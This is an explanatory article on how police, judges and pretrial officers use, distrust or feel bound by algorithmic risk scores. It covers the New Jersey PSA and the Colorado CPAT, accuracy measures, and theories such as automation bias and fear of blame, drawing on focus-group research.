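# How Police and Judicial Officials Use, Distrust or Feel Bound by Algorithmic Risk Scores

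## Risk scores in policing and the courts, and what relying on one means

A risk assessment tool is a checklist, statistical formula or machine-learning model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend, miss a court date or cause harm. Police forces, courts, probation services and prisons use these tools when deciding whom to hold, release or supervise closely. The resulting risk score may be a number or a band (low, medium or high), and it often comes with a recommendation, such as release without bail. *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of more than 200 such tools worldwide. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reports that about two thirds of the US counties in a 2019 survey used one when deciding on release before trial.

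An official still makes the decision. "Official" here means anyone who decides or advises in a criminal case: police officers, prosecutors, judges, and pretrial, probation or prison officers. In focus groups, many of these officials express doubts about the scores. What they do with a score is harder to establish, partly because "relying on" a score can mean several things.

### From the custody desk to the bail hearing

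An arrest in New Jersey is a useful example because several officials see a risk score before the judge does. The state uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known American pretrial tools. The New Jersey Judiciary's *Criminal Division Overview* (2018), a manual for court staff, describes the process.

Suppose police arrest a man without a warrant and take him to the station. An officer scans his fingerprints, which links the new complaint to his criminal record. When the officer asks for a warrant, the courts' software computes a preliminary PSA from that record. *Criminal Justice Reform* (Grant, 2023), a directive from the head of the state's court administration, made this step automatic. The score opens in its own window. After reading and closing it, the officer reviews the complaint and chooses how to submit it, and can still ask for a summons instead.

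The man goes home with a court date if he is given a summons, but goes to the county jail if a warrant is issued. In low-level cases the officer can issue the summons alone. In other cases a municipal judge or an authorised court administrator decides, and also sees the preliminary score. Police must bring a warrant request to one of them within 12 hours of the arrest. The score is already more than advice at this point, because under guidelines from the New Jersey Attorney General certain scores create a presumption in favour of a warrant, as does the tool's warning flag for violence.

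If the warrant is issued, staff of the Pretrial Services Program run the full assessment. Software searches the courts' databases for the man's history and calculates the scores, and a staff member audits the result, sometimes by examining the underlying records. Staff then use a matrix to convert the scores into one of six recommendations. The mildest is release with no conditions. The next three require increasingly frequent reporting by phone or in person, the fifth adds electronic monitoring at home, and the last is "no release recommended". The nature of the charge or a run of recent arrests can raise the recommendation by one or two levels, or directly to "no release recommended". Finally, staff draft an order for the judge to consider.

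The man appears before a judge within 48 hours of reaching the jail. The judge must consider the score, the recommendation, the circumstances of the case and anything the prosecutor and defence lawyer add. The judge must then choose the least restrictive conditions that will bring him back to court and protect other people. The court can keep him in jail until trial only if the prosecutor files a motion and clear and convincing evidence shows that no conditions would suffice. But in American courts generally, the first decision on release usually takes a few minutes, as Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021) point out in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*.

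So the defendants who reach the judge from jail are the ones officials chose to send there after seeing a risk score. A study that looks only at judges will miss any effect the score had at the police station.

### How recorded facts become a recommendation

The PSA is simple. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the project that publishes guidance on the tool, lists nine factors: age at arrest; whether the current charge is violent; whether another charge was pending; earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions; missed court dates in the past two years; older missed dates; and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The tool makes three forecasts, each from a different subset of these factors. Age counts towards the forecast of a new arrest but not the forecast of a missed court date, which uses four items: a pending charge, any prior conviction, recent missed dates and older missed dates.

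Each factor carries points. The tool adds them up and converts the totals for missed court dates and new arrests into two scales from 1 to 6, where 6 is the highest risk. For a new violent arrest, it produces only a flag, present or absent. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools in court, the points appear to be logistic regression results rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easy. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome.

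APPR stresses that the assessment itself does not recommend release or detention. The recommendation comes from a matrix, written by local officials, that pairs scores with conditions. Someone has to decide whether a 20 percent or a 35 percent chance of rearrest counts as high. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call this a normative choice, because a lower cut-off catches more future offenders but also causes more false alarms. A judge who rejects a recommendation may therefore accept the statistics but think that local officials set the cut-offs in the wrong place, or that the pretrial officer should not have raised the case a level.

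Most deployed tools are simple actuarial ones, which assign numerical scores to facts that past data link to the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one machine-learning tool in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Kent and colleagues add the custody tool that Durham Constabulary in England formerly used. They also classify COMPAS, a commercial American product, as machine learning, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi do not. The vendor of COMPAS discloses little about how it works, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, which is a reason to doubt that it uses machine learning.

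Police also use instruments that don't compute a probability. UK forces widely use DASH, a domestic abuse questionnaire designed to structure the conversation between officer and victim. But the resulting risk grade determines who gets specialist support, so Kent and colleagues argue that DASH works as a prediction, whatever its designers intended. They cite one study in which officers' predictions using DASH were little better than chance. With such an instrument, the grade is partly the officer's own judgement, so it is hard to say what "following the tool" would mean.

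### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It has a concrete meaning. Pick at random one person who went on to reoffend and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the reoffender has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(reoffender scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores tie)

A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report values from 0.64 to 0.73 for the six pretrial tools in Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues' review of 11 studies. The review describes the validity of these tools as typically good to excellent, which is generous in everyday terms, since a tool in this range puts the pair in the wrong order about 27 to 36 times in 100. Sentencing tools vary more widely, from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

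The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. It does not show how many people in the "high" band will reoffend, which is what an official at a custody desk would most like to know. That number depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 people reoffend, and the tool flags 200 of the 1,000 as high risk.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total |
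|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 55 | 745 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An official who detains everyone the tool flags locks up 155 people who would not have reoffended and releases 55 who do. More than three quarters of the flags are false alarms. A rule that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, with 900 correct predictions against the tool's 790, which is one reason researchers distrust raw accuracy as a measure.

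But discarding the score is also a mistake. Of the people it flags, 22.5 percent reoffend, compared with about 7 percent of the others. A pretrial service with the staff to supervise 200 people would reach about 20 future reoffenders if it picked people at random, and 45 if it picked people who were flagged. The tool in this example is invented, but its AUC of 0.64 is at the bottom of the range for real tools.

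Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* gives similarly lopsided averages for tools that forecast violent offending. In the high-risk group, 41 percent of people went on to offend violently, while 91 percent of those in the low-risk group did not. A flag is more likely to be a false alarm before trial, because violence is rare at that stage. Typically no more than 1 to 3 percent of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin. If the invented tool had a base rate of 2 percent and nothing else about it changed, only about 1 flag in 20 would be correct.

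An imperfect tool may still predict better than an official's unaided judgement. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues published the most direct test of this in 2025, a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies that compared tools with unstructured judgement, where the assessor weighs up the case without a formal guide. The studies provided 169 effect sizes from 45,673 risk judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better, and the advantage held after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias in the studies and for differences in population and setting. This result matters because the older evidence was weaker than commonly assumed. An earlier review of reviews, on which Viljoen also worked, said that the nature and quality of the support for the common belief that tools predict better was unclear.

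Critics of risk tools constantly cite a 2018 experiment in which Dressel and Farid found COMPAS no more accurate than laypeople, but Kent and colleagues point to published critiques of the experiment's methods and regard it as largely invalid. A more serious complication in comparing judges with algorithms is that a judge knows things the formula does not, such as a defendant's remorse or a gang tattoo, but also takes in things that predict little, such as demeanour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results in comparisons between algorithms and people, and explain why such comparisons are hard to do well. Experiments can put the same question to both, but they leave out much of what a judge would see. Court records reflect real decisions, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released.

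Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes a simulation by Jung and colleagues of a jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90 percent. Had the judges followed a checklist with only two items, age and past failures to appear, they would have detained 30 percent fewer people with no corresponding rise in misconduct. This estimate assumes that judges follow the checklist, which a court cannot take for granted.

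### Override, over-reliance and under-reliance

An override is a decision that departs from the score or the recommendation, whether or not the departure is justified. Some overrides correct the tool's mistakes, and others wrongly reject a sound recommendation. Some have nothing to do with risk, because a judge may also be weighing deterrence or punishment.

The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" do imply that an official used a score badly. Over-reliance means following a score when the official's other information should have led to a different decision. Suppose the man from New Jersey has a recent missed court date on his record, and his lawyer shows that he was in jail in another county that day. A judge who accepts this but still imposes the stricter conditions because the matrix called for them has over-relied on the score. Under-reliance means disregarding a score that would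 have improved the decision, as when a judge detains a low-scoring defendant because he slouched and would not meet her eye.

The outcome of a case does not show which of these happened. In the invented example, 55 of the 800 people without a flag reoffend. Their release was bad luck unless someone had good reason at the time to expect them to reoffend. To identify over-reliance, a researcher needs to know what else the official knew and what a sensible person would have concluded from it, and case files seldom record that.

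### Why agreement is not reliance

Files record whether the decision matched the recommendation, so agreement rates are the easiest figure for agencies and researchers to produce. Even a rate of 95 percent does not prove that officials do whatever the computer recommends.

Suppose an officer sees a risk score in 100 cases and agrees with it in 95, and that his decisions would have matched the score in 85 of the 100 if he hadn't seen it. If seeing the score only ever moved him towards agreement, it changed 10 decisions. Even if it also moved him away from agreement in a few cases, it can't have moved him towards agreement in more than 15, because he would have disagreed in only 15 without it. In the other 80 or more agreements, the officer would have reached the same result from the same criminal record without the score. If his decisions would have matched the score in 95 cases anyway, seeing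 it may have changed nothing.

An officer can agree with the tool without consulting it. Suppose the tool recommends releasing everyone without a flag in the invented group of 1,000. An officer who never looks at the scores and releases all 1,000 people will agree with the tool 80 percent of the time.

Override rates can also make reliance look lower than it is. A judge who overrides 40 of 100 recommendations looks stubborn, but if she would have gone against 70 of them without the score, it changed her decision at least 30 times, about three times as often as it changed the compliant officer's.

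Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework centres on defining a tool's effect as the difference between what people decide alone and what they decide with its advice. Calculating that effect requires the unaided decision, which the file of an aided case does not contain. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin ask for the same comparison from critics who blame the tools for detention. They quote the ProPublica journalists whose investigation of COMPAS began much of the public argument. The journalists had found that people with higher scores spent slightly longer in jail before trial, but conceded that this could have many causes besides the scores swaying judges.

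Even an accurate count of changed decisions doesn't establish whether an officer relies too much on the score. The officer's agreement rate would be 95 percent whether, in most of his 10 changed decisions, the low score stopped him from holding somebody on a hunch or led him to dismiss a well-founded worry about a victim.

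## Why an official might follow, ignore or feel bound by a score

The officer in the last example changed 10 of his 100 decisions after seeing a score. Maybe he learned something from the scores. Or maybe he stopped reading the files once he had the scores, or didn't want to explain later why he had gone against them.

Five explanations of how officials treat scores recur in the research: automation bias, algorithm aversion, selective adherence, protection of professional discretion, and fear of blame. An official may also have a good reason to depart from a score, and any test of these explanations has to allow for that.

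### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the information in a case into three kinds. Recorded facts (X) are the entries a tool can read, such as age, charges and criminal history. Unrecorded facts (U) bear on the risk but are missing from the data. Noise (ε) is whatever catches the official's attention but predicts little or nothing, including the official's own tiredness. The two forecasts then look like this:

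tool's forecast = f(X)

official's forecast = g(X, U, ε)

Here f is the tool's formula and g is the official's own reasoning. The official can do better than the tool by using U and worse by reacting to ε. The official can also do worse with the recorded facts alone because, unlike the formula, a person may weigh a missed court date differently from case to case.

Suppose a defendant has missed two court dates, and his sister, who has since taken him in, tells the judge that she will drive him to the next one. The tool counts the missed dates but has no entry for the sister. A judge who overrides its recommendation and releases him is using a fact the tool lacks, and is probably making a better decision. A judge might also override the tool by detaining a low-scoring defendant because she has released the last four people and feels that a refusal is due. This is the gambler's fallacy, and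 Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence from sequences of decisions that judges occasionally commit it.

Tools differ in the information they record. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, describe HART, Durham's former custody tool, which took 34 predictors from the facts of the arrest and the force's own records. A custody officer who knew of a recent incident in another force's area might therefore have had good reason to doubt a low forecast. The Gangs Matrix, a London police database, gives each person a "harm score" based partly on the judgement of a local gang unit's intelligence manager, so an officer who follows the score is partly relying on a colleague's opinion.

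Yeung and Harkens also complain that developers dismiss the legal and institutional setting of a decision as irrelevant "noise". The word can mislead, because the law may require an official to consider a factor even if it doesn't help predict reoffending.

There is decent evidence that judges react to noise, meaning details that don't help predict what a defendant will do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict judges' bail decisions rather than defendants' conduct. The model did better than the judges at reducing misconduct. Such a model picks up judges' general habits and drops whatever varies from one hearing to the next, so the judges' departures from those habits apparently did more harm than good.

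Overrides of an actual tool look little better on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The remaining judges are the best evidence that overriding a score can be justified. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people when the case had aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how they will behave before trial. The sample had only 62 judges, so the contrast is merely suggestive.

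### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. The idea comes from aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the computer's help (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better.

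Researchers in this tradition distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A custody officer might overlook a threat in the victim's statement because the tool did not flag a risk of violence. He might also detain a man because of a high score even though the file shows that one of the convictions listed belongs to somebody else.

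Experience doesn't necessarily prevent this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of computerised cockpits in scenarios where they could make both kinds of error. When the pilots described how they had decided, they were also likely to "remember" cues that had not been there. If officials do the same, a judge could sincerely but wrongly tell a focus group that she always checks the score against the file.

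A courtroom differs from a cockpit, however, because a pilot monitors many systems at once and may have seconds to react, while a judge usually has lawyers present whose job is to point out what the score missed. The closest match to a cockpit is probably a busy custody suite or a bail court that spends a few minutes on each case. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that workload and individual thinking styles affect how people respond to decision aids, so automation bias should be strongest where officials have the least time.

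Only cases where other evidence contradicts the score can test the theory.

### Algorithm aversion and the defence of discretion

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) credits the idea to Dietvorst and colleagues (2015). It also cites research by Logg and colleagues on the opposite tendency, "algorithm appreciation", so aversion is not necessarily the normal human reaction.

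The word "because" matters in that definition. A judge who ignores a tool after learning that it ranks people badly is sensibly avoiding a bad tool, not showing algorithm aversion. To show algorithm aversion, a researcher has to give officials the same advice, labelled as coming from either a computer or a colleague, and find that it influences them less when the label names a computer. Such an aversion might start when a man with a low score is released and stabs somebody. The custody sergeant who released him might then discount low scores for the next year, though he would have forgiven an experienced colleague the same mistake.

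Officials may also ignore a score without having any view about algorithms. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the usual starting point for research on professional discretion, argues that police officers, lower-court judges and other front-line workers in effect make policy through their choices in individual cases. People with that much latitude have reason to resist whatever narrows it, whether a risk score, a sentencing guideline or a memo from the chief. If this explanation is right, officials would resist a tool more as it became more binding. They would object more to a recommendation than to a bare score, and more still to a recommendation they could reject only in writing.

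*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of American criminal courts, argues that judges use algorithmic tools to manage their own legitimacy under often competing bureaucratic, legal and political pressures. A judge with that aim could reasonably cite a score in one case and ignore it in the next.

Some officials aren't interested in the scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 criminal judges and other court officials, in which judges routinely ignored a tool's recommendations and some people did not know that their courtrooms were meant to have it. Officials who have never heard of a tool cannot be averse to it or feel that it threatens their discretion, so low use is poor evidence for either explanation until someone has established that the officials read the scores.

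### Selective adherence

Selective adherence means following a score when it agrees with what one already thinks and discarding it when it does not. In research on government algorithms, the idea comes mainly from Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration. The existing view may be about the particular suspect, or it may be a stereotype about the suspect's ethnic group. An officer influenced by such a stereotype accepts a high score for a minority suspect but questions the same score for a white one.

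An official who ignores a risk score can appear both to defer to it and to resist it. Suppose an officer leans towards detention in 50 of 100 cases and towards release in the other 50, and the tool agrees with him in 35 of each. If he always acts on his own view, his decisions will match the tool's recommendations in 70 cases and differ in 30, even though the scores changed nothing. Someone who looked only at the 70 matches might diagnose automation bias, and someone who looked only at the 30 differences might diagnose algorithm aversion.

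Selective adherence is harder to test for because sensible weighing of evidence can look similar. An officer who has strong evidence that a suspect is dangerous shouldn't release him because of one low score from a mediocre tool. An officer adheres selectively only if he gives scores that contradict his view less weight than their accuracy deserves, while accepting equally uncertain scores that suit him.

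In *'Just like I thought'*, a Dutch experiment with a realistic mock predictive policing system, police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. This fits selective adherence well, although officers who had good intuition and knew it would behave the same way. If the theory is right, an accurate tool will do little to correct a biased official, because he will disregard its recommendations when they contradict his biased judgment.

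### Fear of blame

An official who fears blame may follow a score that he does not believe. In McLaughlin and Spiess's mathematical model of this, a recommendation can change a decision by changing either the official's estimate of the risk or the consequences he would face for a mistake. If he releases somebody against a recommendation to detain and the person does harm, he suffers an extra loss, which might be an audit or a public backlash.

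Take an official who puts the chance of harm after release at 10 percent. The costs here are invented, and they are costs to him, not to society. A needless detention costs him 5. With no score on file, harm after release costs him 40. His expected costs are:

release: 0.10 × 40 = 4

detain: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

Release is cheaper, so he releases. Now put a high score on file. The same harm would cost him 100, because everyone could see that the tool had warned him:

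release: 0.10 × 100 = 10

detain: 0.90 × 5 = 4.5

He detains, although he still thinks the chance of harm is 10 percent. More generally, he detains when his own estimate of the risk is above

D / (D + H)

where D is the cost to him of a needless detention and H is the cost to him of harm after release. With no score, the threshold is 5/45, or about 11 percent. With a high score it is 5/105, a little under 5 percent. The fear of blame therefore changes the decision for people whose risk he puts between about 5 and 11 percent, and for nobody else.

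A low score can protect an official who releases a defendant. Suppose he counts a needless detention as a loss of 5 and harm after a release as a loss of 40, but only 20 if the file shows that the tool also rated the defendant low risk. The low score then raises the risk above which he would detain from 5/45, or about 11 percent, to 5/25, or 20 percent. If he puts a defendant's risk at 15 percent, he will detain the defendant when there is no score (an expected loss of 6 from release and 4.25 from detention) but release him when there is a low one (3 against 4.25). Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that lenient recommendations may affect bail judges this way, by reducing their liability for mistakes.

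McLaughlin and Spiess's equations give a similar result in a different way. They keep the weight on harm the same but add weight to needlessly detaining someone against a recommendation to release. If this raised the weight on a needless detention from 5 to 10, the threshold would be 10/50, which is again 20 percent. Decisions alone could not show which of the two weights had changed.

But they suspect that the penalty for needless detention is often small, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Fear of blame should therefore make officials rarely willing to release against a high score, but willing to detain against a low one if they are worried enough. In the example, the official detains a defendant whose risk he puts at 30 percent, despite the low score. Automation bias, by contrast, should make officials accept mistaken low scores about as readily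 as mistaken high ones.

In the model, fear of blame can also lead officials to disregard information that the tool lacks. An official who is certain of the outcome has nothing to fear and decides as before, but one who is unsure may follow the tool even when that information points the other way. McLaughlin and Spiess show that in some settings this makes decisions worse than they would be with no recommendation. One remedy they propose is to withhold borderline scores. Doing so would also make a good experiment, because if officials used scores only as information, withholding some could only make decisions worse. An improvement would therefore be evidence that the scores had been distorting decisions.

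McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same distortion from loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. An official who treats the recommendation as his reference point will feel worse about a mistake he made by departing from it than about one he made by following it, even if no one else ever finds out. If only the official can see the score, fear of blame should disappear but this private regret should persist.

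Having to answer for a decision may also make people more careful. Among the pilots whom Mosier and colleagues studied, those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. The evidence is limited because the researchers found this pattern afterwards, in what pilots reported about themselves. When they varied how accountable the pilots were, performance did not change significantly. The effect may depend on what people expect to answer for. An official who must justify his reasoning has a motive to check the score, but one who will answer only for the outcome can use the score as an excuse.

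Elections naturally vary how much scrutiny judges face. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges' release decisions returned to normal shortly after competitive partisan elections, with little change in misconduct by defendants. The judges evidently responded to the election, but they did not use the algorithm more effectively under the extra scrutiny.

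### Telling the explanations apart

Sometimes an official follows a score because a rule requires it. In Durham, only people HART rated as moderate risk could join the force's rehabilitation programme, so a custody officer who kept out a man rated high risk may have had no opinion of the score. Where officials do have a choice, the five explanations lead to different predictions, and more than one may apply to the same official.

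| Explanation | Predicted behaviour | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Accepts mistaken scores, high or low, without checking the file, especially when busy | Officials catch errors just as often with a score as without one |
| Algorithm aversion | Gives a computer's advice less weight than the same advice from a person | The label makes no difference, or the computer's advice carries more weight |
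| Selective adherence | Accepts scores that match a prior view and discounts equally informative ones that do not | Contrary scores move officials as much as their accuracy warrants |
| Protection of discretion | Resists a tool more as it becomes more binding, whatever its source | Officials resist optional scores as much as binding recommendations |
| Fear of blame | Seldom releases against a high score that others can see; releases more readily with a low one on file | Officials behave the same way when nobody else can see the score |

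## Focus groups with judges, prosecutors and pretrial officers

A simple way to find out why officials follow or discard a score is to ask them. In a focus group, a moderator puts open questions to several people at once and encourages them to talk to each other. Researchers then sort what people said in the recording into themes. For *Practitioner Perceptions of the Use and Utility of Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Terranova, Ward and colleagues (2020) held 14 focus groups with people who calculate one state's pretrial risk scores, argue over them in court or use them to decide cases.

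### The Colorado tool and its users

Terranova and colleagues describe the state only as Midwestern, but they thank Colorado officials for their help. Terranova and Ward (2020), in *Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool Validation Project Final Report*, identify the tool as the Colorado Pretrial Assessment Tool, or CPAT. It dates from 2012, and 25 of the state's 64 counties were using it by late 2017. Corder (2020), in *Researchers Improve Bail Risk Assessment Tool in Colorado*, writes that the assessment involves a 10- to 15-minute interview, which a pretrial officer conducts in jail within a day of the arrest.

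The officer scores 12 items. Seven come from criminal records, and the other five depend on what the person says about their phone, housing, drinking and mental health treatment. The points add up to a total between 0 and 82, which puts the person in one of four risk categories, with category 1 the lowest.

The tool gives no points for the seriousness of the current charge or for missed court dates. So a 40-year-old man with a phone, a home he pays for and no record can score 0 whether the police arrested him for shoplifting or for sexually assaulting a child. A woman arrested for the first time who has no phone and no home scores 18, which puts her in Category 2.

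Terranova and Ward tested the CPAT on 3,386 cases from 2015 and 2016. Its AUC for predicting a new arrest or a missed court date was 0.58, slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. They could not distinguish its predictions of new violent arrests from chance. Because the tool predicted poorly, the focus group participants' doubts about it are weak evidence that they disliked algorithms in general.

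The researchers first looked for participants through an online survey, which 382 judges, lawyers and pretrial staff answered in spring 2018. At the end, respondents could volunteer for a focus group. Too few volunteers replied to the invitation or could come, so the heads of pretrial services in each county recruited more people by email. Some offices picked one or two staff to represent them. The agencies that ran the tool therefore helped choose who would discuss it.

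In May and June 2018, 109 people from six counties took part in 14 focus groups. Six groups were for pretrial officers and their supervisors, with 41 participants. The other eight included 68 judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, jail staff and administrators. Five counties held one group of each kind, so judges there shared a group with the kinds of lawyers who appear before them. Only the sixth county had enough volunteers for separate groups of judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

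Each session lasted an hour and took place in a conference room at a courthouse or an administrative building. One researcher led the discussion, a second assisted and at least one more took notes. The researchers first asked broad questions about how participants felt about the tool and how useful it was, then asked about training, support for the tool and possible changes to it. Afterwards they transcribed the recordings, removed identifying details and used software to group similar comments under common labels. The two lead authors compared the resulting themes and settled disagreements by discussion. They do not report how often the coders agreed, so readers cannot check how consistently the comments were grouped.

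### "A piece of information"

Participants broadly agreed that the score should be used alongside professional judgement. One prosecutor called it "a piece of information" and said that prosecutors were not "heavily relying upon" it, because they still had to "do the work" on each case. A pretrial officer wanted to use it as a foundation, calling it "a starting point" and "an anchor".

The prosecutor and the officer may be describing quite different amounts of influence. A prosecutor who reads the whole file regardless might reach the same position without the score, while an officer who starts from the score and adjusts will probably finish near it. Psychologists use the word "anchoring" for this habit of keeping estimates too close to the first number seen, though the officer presumably meant the word as reassurance.

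Participants in the judges' and lawyers' groups said that the score occasionally differed from their own view of the risk. If so, those conflicts are the best evidence of how much officials rely on the score. Group after group gave the example of a defendant charged with a sex offence who scores low. Low-scoring defendants in these counties usually got a personal recognizance bond, or release on a promise to return, but participants expected the judge to override the score in this case and keep the defendant in jail.

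That override is arguably reasonable. The CPAT forecasts any new arrest or missed court date, however minor, so a judge can accept its forecast and still worry more about what the defendant would do if the forecast were wrong.

But Terranova and colleagues report that judges hesitated particularly over *high-profile* sexual offences. Publicity makes a mistaken release more embarrassing for the judge without making the defendant more dangerous, so the same override also fits the theory that officials fear blame. A moderator could have distinguished the two motives by asking about an equally serious charge that no newspaper had covered, but the published quotations include no such exchange.

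One judge who handled first appearances said they gave the score the same weight in a child sexual assault case as in any other, for consistency, and then considered the charge and the person's history "independent of the score". It's hard to see how this works in practice, because if a charge of that kind always outweighs a low score, the score has no effect on those cases.

According to one magistrate judge, defence lawyers always argue for release, prosecutors always argue against it, and both cite the CPAT only when it supports them. "If it's not in their favor they disregard it," the judge said, calling this "completely aggravating". An advocate's job is to argue one side, so this apparent selective adherence is weak evidence of what the lawyers privately believe.

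Lawyers can protect a judge from automation bias only if they argue about the score. A prosecutor who thinks a low score is wrong for a particular defendant could explain why. If the prosecutor doesn't mention it, the judge has the score but no argument about it from either side, which is roughly what this judge described: "I'm not getting any help from the litigants."

A public defender had a different complaint: "The same person could see three different judges and get three different results". Participants disliked this inconsistency but still wanted judges to keep the discretion that produces it. If the defender is right, judges are not all following the tool's recommendations. We can't conclude more than that from the remark, because nobody sees the same defendant go before three judges. The tool may have made judges more consistent and still left differences that a defender would notice.

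Terranova and colleagues conclude that officials often follow their own judgement when it conflicts with a score. Judges overrode recommendations in every county the researchers visited, but the researchers did not try to estimate how frequently, so "often" is based on what participants said about themselves and each other.

### Supervision, and changes to the score itself

Pretrial staff seemed to rely much more on the score for decisions about supervision. They used a defendant's risk category to decide how often he or she had to check in or take a drug test after release. "I don't think it was created to do that," one supervisor said, but the score gave "a good baseline", and case managers could adjust the schedule later. Every county in the study had a matrix that matched risk categories to levels of supervision.

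Nobody had tested the CPAT for this purpose. A forecast that someone may miss court does not show what would get them there. Of two defendants with the same score, one might need a text message the day before and the other might need treatment for an addiction. A supervisor said of random drug testing that "we are just ordering it for everyone, because we don't know". Officials could rely on the category without much faith in the tool, because they had to set some schedule and had no other number to use.

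Officials also relied on facts that the tool left out. The bond report that judges received listed the defendant's drug history, employment and past missed court dates separately from the score. Participants also mentioned ties to the community, the seriousness of the charge and how full the jail was. A prosecutor called the category "just a guideline" and said that "our community values" would count too.

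Some officers changed the score before the judge saw it, which makes reliance harder to measure. The CPAT's instructions require officers to accept the defendant's answer about problems with alcohol. In some counties, officers overruled a defendant who denied having a problem but had, say, five convictions for drunk driving ("we'll override that and say yes"). That adds four points, enough to move someone with 14 to 17 points out of Category 1. A judge who then follows the higher category is following both the tool and the officer's correction of it, but the decision would appear in the court's records as simple agreement.

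Pretrial officers had formal training on the CPAT twice a year, partly to prevent such differences between counties, but judges and lawyers had none. Participants overwhelmingly wanted more training. One county judge said that without understanding the instrument and the theory behind it, "it's hard to have a lot of confidence", and a pretrial officer said "there's just not a lot of faith in the tool as it is".

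Participants thought that training officials only in scoring would not win their support, and that officials also needed to know why the developers had picked these questions and how well the questions worked. That is a sensible request, but it could easily backfire, because a judge who learned that the CPAT had an AUC of 0.58 and did not count past missed court dates would have good reason to trust it less.

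### What has happened to the tool since

Terranova and Ward used the survey, the focus groups and case records to design a replacement called the CPAT-R. Officers in seven counties piloted it for three months from November 2018. The pilot version had an AUC of 0.65 among the 3,757 defendants who were released. The recommended version, published in July 2020, has nine items. Comparing the CPAT-R with the tool it was designed to replace is a rough test of whether officials were right about what was missing.

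| Officials' complaint | CPAT (82 points) | CPAT-R (20 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores past missed court dates | No points | Up to 6 points |
| Asks about alcohol but not drugs | 4 points for past or current alcohol problems | 1 point for current alcohol or drug problems |
| Penalises poverty | Up to 18 points for phone and housing | Phone and housing gone; 2 points for having neither a job nor a place in education |
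| Depends on what defendants say | 5 of 12 items | 2 of 9 items |
| Ignores the seriousness of the current charge | No points | No points |

The officials were right about missed court dates. Judges who looked at that line of the bond report were using real information that the score lacked, so some of their overrides were probably sound. Terranova and Ward also included the type and severity of offences among the candidate items for the new tool, but none of the final nine items concerns the current charge. This is a reason to doubt that the seriousness of the charge helps much in predicting who will be arrested or miss court, though a judge may still care about it because of the harm at stake.

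On 1 March 2021 the chief judge of the district that includes Mesa County withdrew its bond guidelines, which had relied partly on the CPAT. Mesa was one of the seven counties in the project. *Order Vacating Administrative Order 2018-01 (Bond Guidelines)* (Flynn, 2021) cites a letter from the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group. In the letter, the ACLU used Terranova and Ward's data to argue that the CPAT wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk 1.2 times as often as white defendants, although about 30 percent of both groups were rearrested or missed court. For the top two categories of the CPAT-R, the replacement for the CPAT, it calculated a ratio of 1.5. Terranova and Ward had reported comparable error rates across race and gender for the recommended version, but the ACLU objected that they had based this on a limited set of test data.

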